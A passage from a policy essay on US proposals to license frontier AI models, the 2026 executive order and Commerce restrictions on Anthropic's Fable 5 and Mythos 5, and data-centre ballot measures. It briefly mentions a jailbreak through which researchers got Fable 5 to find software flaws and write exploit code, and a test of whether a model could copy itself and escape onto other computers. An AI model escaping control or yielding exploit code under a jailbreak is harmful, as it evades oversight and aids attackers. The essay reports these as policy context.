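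2. It runs trials in three phases. The first usually involves fewer than 100 people and looks for dangerous effects. The last may involve thousands and normally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
3. It applies for approval to treat a named disease, with evidence that the drug works and is safe enough for that use.
4. FDA staff check the data, may inspect the factory and sometimes consult outside experts. A standard review takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application.
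5. If the FDA refuses, it explains in writing what is missing. The company can do more work and reapply, ask for a hearing or give up.
6. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw the drug.

The best-known success of US drug licensing was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better data and never approved it. Congress tightened the law in 1962. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the change had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. His critics replied that the decline had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

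The third step is the hardest to apply to AI. A drug company names a disease and measures whether patients recover, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and developers have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough. Developers also change their models often, while an approved pill stays the same.

Whether a licensing review is worth the delay depends heavily on how good the tests are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one frontier model in 100 would cause $100 billion in damage and the tests catch half of those. The review then prevents an expected $500 million in damage per model. If users gain $5 million a day from a new model, a 30-day wait costs them $150 million. If the tests also wrongly block 2% of safe models, each worth $10 billion, the expected loss is another $198 million. The total cost is $348 million, so the review is worth having. But if the tests catch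 only a fifth of the dangerous models, the review prevents $200 million in damage and costs more than it saves.

### Altman's proposal and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 16 May 2023, at the first of the six Senate hearings that Leach analysed, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then check each model against the standards. Altman thought computing power was the easiest way to set the licensing threshold, but he preferred one based on what a model could do.

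Another witness, the AI critic Gary Marcus, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a company offers a product to 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea of a body that could issue and revoke licences. Josh Hawley was doubtful because he thought companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and he suggested letting people sue instead. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre an agency without enough money and scientific expertise.

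In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a law that combined licensing with the right to sue. Companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks, control the quality of their data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face conflict-of-interest rules, which partly answered Hawley's worry. The framework also included protections for consumers and children, so it covered much more than catastrophes.

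Congress never enacted a licensing requirement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests, but he did not require them to get a licence. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that September with a bill that would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

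### Capture, open models and OpenAI's change of position

The main objection to the 2023 proposal was that licensing would protect companies that already had a licence from start-ups that could not wait for one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving away models that competed with theirs.

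Open models posed a separate problem, because revoking a licence would have little effect once people had downloaded copies. An agency that took this danger seriously might refuse to license any powerful open model, which would most hurt the researchers and small firms that build on free models.

Altman had anticipated part of this. He told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote the same month that projects below a significant capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits. A size threshold answers the objection about start-ups, at least until computing becomes cheap enough for them to exceed it. Legislators could keep raising the threshold, but that would exempt models with abilities that once worried them. A threshold also doesn't help a well-funded newcomer, which would need approval from the incumbents' regulator.

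By May 2025 Altman opposed the kind of mandatory vetting he had once proposed. This fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted a licence to keep out competitors, because it had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023 and so more to gain from one. He may have changed his mind about how much vetting would burden developers. Or the proposal may have carried little risk for OpenAI in 2023, when Congress seemed unlikely to accept it, and more once states were writing bills. Licensing lost its most prominent supporter in the industry, and the Republicans who took over the Senate in 2025 were already asking about barriers to innovation.

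### Licensing the regulators instead

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) answer the capture objection differently, with an idea they first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a law professor, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company their system would regulate. They see problems with both of the usual choices, because government officials lack the technical skill to turn legal goals into tests, and industry standards bodies have that skill but were not elected to decide how much risk the public should bear.

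In a regulatory market, the government sets a goal and licenses private regulators to achieve it. For hiring software, the goal might be that employers do not reject older applicants at an unjustifiably higher rate. To get a licence, a firm must show the government that its methods achieve this. Every employer that uses the software must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could sample decisions automatically and penalise violations. The government audits the regulators' results. Dean Ball's scheme for private governance, by contrast, is voluntary.

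Competition could lower the cost for a start-up and encourage firms to invent better tests. But as in Ball's scheme, companies might pick the most lenient regulator. The government's audits are meant to prevent this, but they work only if officials can measure the outcome. Fraudulent payments and car accidents happen often enough to count, but disasters caused by frontier models are too rare. If a private regulator's clients go five years without one, the regulator may be strict or just lucky. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme won't suit every case, and it seems to suit hiring better than the dangers that led Altman to call for licensing.

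### The order of 2 June 2026

The question of who may build and release a model returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He opened with the innovation argument, writing that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

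The first was a classified set of tests for hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary arrangement under which developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the selected companies get the model, so the public may wait longer. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

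According to the Council on Foreign Relations, early access is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers can exploit them. The think tank expects this to be difficult, since finding a flaw is often easier than getting everyone to install the repair. The America First Policy Institute, which views the order favourably, says it standardises what companies already did, such as OpenAI's programme of early access for trusted defenders.

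According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, a May draft had allowed a review of up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. In the invented example above, a 90-day review would raise the cost of the wait to $450 million. The tests would then have to catch about 65% of dangerous models to be worth it, compared with about 35% for a 30-day review. Nobody has published the real figures for either side of that calculation.

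The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Trump had not defined a covered model and that major developers could decline to take part. On 8 June, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power.

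### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model, inside or outside the United States, without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026).

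The ban applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company called the technique narrow and argued that recalling a model on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

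According to Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the openly available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the ban denied foreign users little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic did this testing itself, and Commerce has published no evidence that outsiders could compare with the results.

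Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed the letter. Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best counterargument is that a rival can copy some of Fable's abilities by training a model on many of its answers. However, the rules do not treat the release of compiled software as an export in this way, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The legal weakness made little immediate difference to Anthropic, because challenging a letter takes longer than obeying it.

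Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to restore access, and "who in the administration decides". A licensing statute would have settled most of these questions before anyone applied it. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, who a year earlier had supported stopping states from enforcing AI laws. In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

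Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers expanded early access to future models. It had already cooperated with them for nearly two years, so the letter was not the only reason for the promise.

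### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model to the public on 9 July, after saying it had received the go-ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary in the preceding weeks.

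Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the programme is voluntary in name only. The timing supports him, and OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A White House official also denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

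Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that officials from several agencies will review each model and that the government will keep models in secure facilities and log who uses them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release, so the problem of copies that nobody can recall, which senators left unresolved in 2023, remains.

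*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether companies can share covered models with foreign governments. The table compares the 2023 proposal with what the administration did.

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Commerce letter, June 2026 |
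| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems? | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What evidence? | Tests, risk management, data controls, incident reports | Classified tests | None specified |
| Who judges? | An independent body | The NSA director, after consulting others | The commerce secretary |
| What follows a refusal? | The company has no licence | No penalty in the order | Penalties for giving foreigners access |

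### Why an administration opposed to regulation did this

Trump's officials had used the innovation argument against this kind of control. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era export rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Harvard essay notes that the same rule would have created a category for exports of model weights. Commerce thus repealed a written rule that could have supported controls on the most powerful models, and a year later it relied on a private letter instead.

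This is less contradictory than it looks, because the innovation argument is about rules. People who make it usually point to a bill's text and the burdens it would impose, and a decision about one model gives them no text to criticize in advance. For years they had also appealed to national security by citing the race with China. Once a model appeared that could help an adversary break into American computers, the same concern became a reason to delay a release.

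Many supporters of the innovation argument objected to the controls, which suggests that they believed the argument. Adam Thierer saw a "vibe shift" in the administration and worried about what it could do to "politically unfavored actors", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He had reason to worry, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 make it less likely that hostility to Anthropic explains all of the controls. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the controls could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that executives who had backed deregulation now considered the improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed. Companies can estimate the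 cost of a published rule and plan for it, which they can't do when controls arrive by letter on a Friday evening.

### What the security reviews cover and what they leave out

The turn to national security focused federal policy on two useful questions: what a new model can do and who should get it first. Congress had spent much of 2025 on who may regulate AI, and less time on either question. But the order's tests measure only hacking ability, so a model could fall below the threshold even if it helps someone make a biological virus, rejects older job applicants or encourages a teenager's suicide.

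Bias and consumer protection had mostly left the federal agenda before Mythos appeared, so security did not displace them. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from "AI safety" under Biden's order to "AI security", but Trump had rescinded Biden's order 16 months earlier. Security is more likely to have displaced disclosure. Six months before the June order, the administration wanted to explore a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order doesn't mention one. Days after Trump signed it, officials reportedly told the government's AI testers to stop publishing their evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

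Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed hacking test could teach people how to hack. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they need a review. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, can currently read the framework. A start-up cannot look up whether its next model would be covered. In 2023 critics feared that licensing would favour incumbents, but the senators' framework would at least have produced a public law.

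An applicant also needs to know the reasons for a refusal to challenge it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. American courts have generally insisted on clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge when officials require permission before someone publishes. The June order offers companies none of these, and Trump specified that it creates no right enforceable in court. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

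Even a fair and public review of new releases would not have covered the unreleased models behind the Hugging Face attack.

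## The public interest: who benefits, who bears the cost and who decides

In June 2026, officials and a few companies decided who could use the newest AI models first. The people whom those models might help or harm had no part in the decision. Taking a public-interest view means starting with those people and asking who benefits from AI, who bears the costs and who decides. That November, American voters gave unusually direct answers when dozens of communities voted on data centres, the large buildings where companies train and run AI models.

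### What governments said AI was for

Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, examined how 49 policy documents from the EU and the United States described the purpose of AI. Governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks published the documents between 2016 and 2018, before any of the AI bills described so far. The two purposes she looked for were economic growth, including staying ahead of other countries, and solving problems such as disease, poverty and climate change, which she calls societal challenges.

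Ulnicane found both purposes, often in the same document, though she doesn't count how many contained both. A US research plan credited AI with benefits to society and greater national competitiveness in a single sentence. She had set out to study the controversy between the two purposes but found no open dispute. The documents mentioned both goals without discussing when one might have to give way. They offer no guidance to a government that can fund only one project and might have to choose between a model that would sell well abroad and one that diagnoses a disease of the poor.

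The documents tended to present regulation as a threat to competitiveness. The main exception was the European Commission, which called a solid ethical and regulatory framework one of Europe's strengths in the global competition over AI. But because this argument defended rules as a competitive advantage, it was vulnerable once politicians decided that rules were making Europe less competitive.

Ulnicane argues that putting growth first is as much a value judgement as putting societal challenges first. She is responding to scholars who describe the growing interest in those challenges as a "normative turn", as if pursuing growth had been a neutral, technical goal. Her point also applies to the innovation argument, where a legislator who asks how much growth a rule would prevent can seem more neutral than one who asks who would benefit from that growth.

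Her second purpose, however, is only part of a public-interest framing. A government can promise that AI will improve health without saying whose medical records will train it or who will pay for its mistakes. The study also covers only what governments wrote, and she leaves the question of whether policy matched the rhetoric to later research.

### Three governments ask for comments

Inviting comments is one way for governments to find out what the public wants from AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared how Australia, the United States and Colombia did this.

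| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Open-weight models | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Time to comment | Nine weeks | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Comments received | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Share from business | 30% | 12% | 25% |
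| Result | A published response and a temporary expert group | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A final roadmap, six days after comments closed |

That is about one comment for every 50,000 Australians and one for every million Americans. The three governments did little to publicise the consultations, and the American notice contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, a format that favours people who respond to such notices as part of their job. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. During its consultation, an official inquiry published its report on "Robodebt", a scheme that had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments, which may have prompted more people to comment.

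Aaronson and Moreno report much more about who commented than about what they said. Anonymous American commenters strongly supported open models. Some Australians asked for specialised oversight and a lasting role for outside experts.

Officials in Colombia said that comments had improved the roadmap, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and identified no changes. In the United States, the official in charge said his agency had "listened to concerns". By the dates in the study, he said this six days before the comment period closed.

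Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which published what it had heard, answered particular submissions and set up an expert group that some submitters had wanted. They also describe the American commenters as insiders, although three-quarters were individuals and a third of those were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many were insiders. Their evidence is strongest for Colombia, where officials had less than a week to read the comments and rewrite the document.

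The study uses a scale of public participation that runs from informing people, through consulting them, to empowering them, which means letting them make the final decision. All three governments stopped near consulting. People could tell officials who they thought should benefit from AI, but officials were free to ignore them.

### Two plans in July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published a strategy for AI. The day before, more than 90 organisations, including unions, consumer groups and environmental groups, had published a rival statement, the People's AI Action Plan, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*. The AI Now Institute helped lead the effort.

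The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The first item under the plan's first heading is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The rival statement, published by the AI Now Institute, says that American AI must deliver "first and foremost for the American people". The table compares the two documents' answers to three questions.

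| Question | White House plan | People's AI Action Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For whom is AI built? | For a country in a race with its competitors | For the public, ahead of technology companies' profits |
| Who is protected? | Developers, from regulation; the country, from its rivals | Workers, patients, children, people whom police and immigration officers monitor, and residents near data centres |
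| Who is heard? | Federal officials, after companies had sent in recommendations | Teachers, workers, health-care providers, parents and affected communities, who may also decide against using AI |

The contrast is less complete than it appears in the table. The executive order behind the White House plan also mentions "human flourishing", as Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) note in a legal briefing. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that "we must center American workers" (White House, 2025). The coalition also wanted "robust innovation" and accused the administration of creating a false choice between innovation and safety.

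The president of a nurses' union in the coalition illustrated how the two approaches differ. She supported AI that helps nurses care for patients and opposed AI that hospitals use to cut labour costs. Suppose a program saves each nurse an hour per shift. A hospital could give that hour to patients or employ fewer nurses. Either choice would count as higher productivity, so productivity figures alone would not show whether patients or the hospital benefited.

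The coalition left concrete proposals to its members, who work on subjects as different as immigration and children's safety online. Groups this varied can more easily agree that the public should decide than agree on specific policies. The White House plan was not legally binding either, but it gave officials specific instructions. For example, the budget office was to work with agencies so that those agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal money, according to EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025).

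Both sides tried to choose which question was debated. The AI Now Institute has urged its allies to make AI "a fight about power, not progress", an attempt by critics of the industry at what Schattschneider called displacement. The institute reports that its co-director, Amba Kak, predicted officials would respond to questions about jobs, air, water and children with "But what about China?" The critics had far less money than the industry. Eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to a report cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

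### Forty-one votes on data centres

Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, apparently held the first American referendum aimed at data centres in April 2026, according to E&E News' *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*. By the November elections, CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), but Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports 45 measures, and Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports 13 states.

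*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 votes, 21 of which were in Ohio. Several Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, about half the power of a centre then under construction near Los Angeles. A Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Opponents' only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, so officials there could still approve a data centre.

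*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the industry across all the measures. These places were atypical, because citizens had started more than half of the measures, and people rarely petition against something their neighbours want. But *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) reports a similar figure from a national poll in September, in which 72% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65% in March.

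Opponents worried most about electricity bills, but also about noise, air pollution and the water used for cooling. Mahoney links the votes to an older struggle over who benefits from industry and who bears its burdens. He traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups had challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. One of those groups also joined the People's AI Action Plan.

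Whether a data centre raises other people's bills depends on how much the utility spends to serve it and how the utility divides its costs among customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200,000 customers pay $100 million a year for a utility's lines and power stations. The utility then spends another $40 million a year on equipment to serve a new data centre, which uses a fifth of the electricity and pays a fifth of the total cost. The data centre pays $28 million of the new $140 million total and the other customers pay $112 million, which is $60 more each than before. If the new equipment cost only $20 million a year, the other customers would pay $96 million and save $20 each.

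A town can't control electricity prices by banning data centres, because a company might build in the next town and connect to the same utility. State regulators have more power over them. Georgia's voters elect their regulators, and Ruddock reports that Democrats won control of the commission in November, after the effect of data centres on utility bills had become an issue in earlier elections.

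### The industry's reply

In May 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce gave its allies a guide to defending data centres, *Data Center Advocacy* (2026). It credits the industry with 600,000 direct jobs and $162.7 billion a year in tax revenue. It says some Virginia counties have used data centre revenue to hold down residential property tax rates while spending more on schools. It also cites a pledge by seven large developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, to pay for the power and grid equipment they need without passing the costs to households. If a company kept that promise in the example above, nobody else's bill would rise.

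The jobs figure is less impressive for any one town. By the Chamber's own account, a large campus typically supports 100 to 150 permanent jobs. These jobs pay well, with technicians earning an average of $85,000, but most of the work comes during construction.

Some towns still find the offer attractive. Jay, Maine, lost a fifth of its tax base when a paper mill closed, and it secured a $550 million data centre expected to create more than 100 permanent jobs, according to the think tank Third Way. The government-relations firm MultiState, evidently describing the same project, says that nobody spoke for or against it before local officials approved it unanimously. A data centre on the site of a closed mill helps replace jobs and tax revenue the town has already lost, whereas one on farmland can seem to take something away.

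The Chamber's guide also includes polls that tested its messages. In one, 63% of people found the argument about jobs convincing. The message about keeping America competitive in AI did much worse with the general public, although 61% of Republicans found it convincing. The Chamber therefore advised its allies to use arguments about the modern economy with Republicans and business audiences. In communities, it advised them to start by promising to listen and then talk about local tax revenue.

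These results are only a rough guide, because several pollsters asked different questions. But they suggest that the Chamber, a leading business group, expected the innovation argument to do poorly with people who would live next to a data centre. It instead took up its opponents' question and argued that the community would benefit.

Not everyone believed the promise to listen. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) reports that an industry group's president said its advertisements in seven states were meant to provide transparency, but that the Oregon campaign would not reveal who had paid for them. Even some opponents of a ban blamed the industry for the frustration. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) quotes an official of a manufacturers' group that opposed a proposed statewide ban,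 who said that such frustration "does not come out of nowhere".

### Why data centres reached the ballot

The simplest reason people voted on data centres is that many American towns let residents put a question on the ballot by collecting signatures, and the result often binds local officials. Voters have no such procedure for federal laws. A voter who wants safety audits of frontier models has to choose between candidates who differ on dozens of other issues, and then wait for Congress to act. Megan Mullin, a political scientist quoted by Thornton, said that people can use local measures "at a time when people are feeling helpless" about the broader forces shaping their future.

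Residents can also easily see how a data centre affects them. They can judge a generator across the road without understanding compute thresholds, and any rise in electricity prices shows up in their monthly bills. By contrast, the woman in Denver whom hiring software rejected may never learn that the software was biased.

Many residents also felt that officials had already decided without them. Some local governments had offered tax breaks and signed agreements to keep their talks with developers secret. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had supported a $6 billion data centre, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026).

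Opposition to data centres came from both parties. In Wisconsin, 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the costs outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. Ohio's Republican candidate for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy, proposed a moratorium on building data centres until the state passed a law, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). A year earlier, Republicans in Congress had wanted a moratorium on state AI laws.

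The votes on data centres are weak evidence of what Americans want from AI law. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might vote against a data centre for the same reasons they would oppose a noisy warehouse. The issue mattered less to voters than the cost of living, according to Fortune. Polls on speed and safety are better evidence, although people answering a poll don't have to live with the result.

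### Objections to the framing

Every side claims to serve the public interest. The White House, the unions, the Chamber of Commerce and the people who circulated petitions in Ohio all said they were acting for ordinary Americans, and Adam Thierer says the same when he opposes a rule. Invoking the public interest therefore can't settle a dispute, but it becomes useful when people have to say who gains, who pays and how much. Regulators can check the developers' pledge to cover their own electricity costs against people's bills, but they can't check a promise of "shared prosperity" that way.

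Letting local residents decide can also be bad for everyone else. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 5,000 residents $400 a year in noise and lost property value, and be worth $1 a year to each of 10 million users elsewhere. The residents would lose $2 million a year and the users would gain $10 million, but only the residents vote. If residents everywhere vote on this basis, the country could have too few data centres even though each town's choice was sensible. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures cited by Thornton, though some may go ahead later or elsewhere.

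The usual remedy is compensation. In this example the company could pay each resident $600 a year, a total of $3 million, and leave both groups better off. But residents have to trust the company to keep paying, and secret negotiations make that harder. A ban can move the harm to a town whose residents are poorer or less organised. Black activists have fought for years against companies putting polluting industry in such towns, and a series of successful local bans elsewhere could leave those towns worse off.

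People who use this framing have given much less attention to catastrophic risk. The coalition's launch statement covers jobs, schools, policing, children, air and water, but not engineered viruses or loss of control over AI systems. The coalition's members mostly represent people whom AI already affects, and no union or neighbourhood group represents everyone who might die in a future disaster. The ballot measures do not address catastrophic risk either. A town can ban a data centre because of its generators without anyone asking what the models inside could do, and the developer can train the same model in another state.

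Supporters of the public-interest framing could still apply it to catastrophic risks, because a company that takes a large risk keeps most of the profit while the public bears most of the danger. Those exposed to it would have less say in a FRONTIER Act audit than the voters of Granville, Ohio, had over a data centre.
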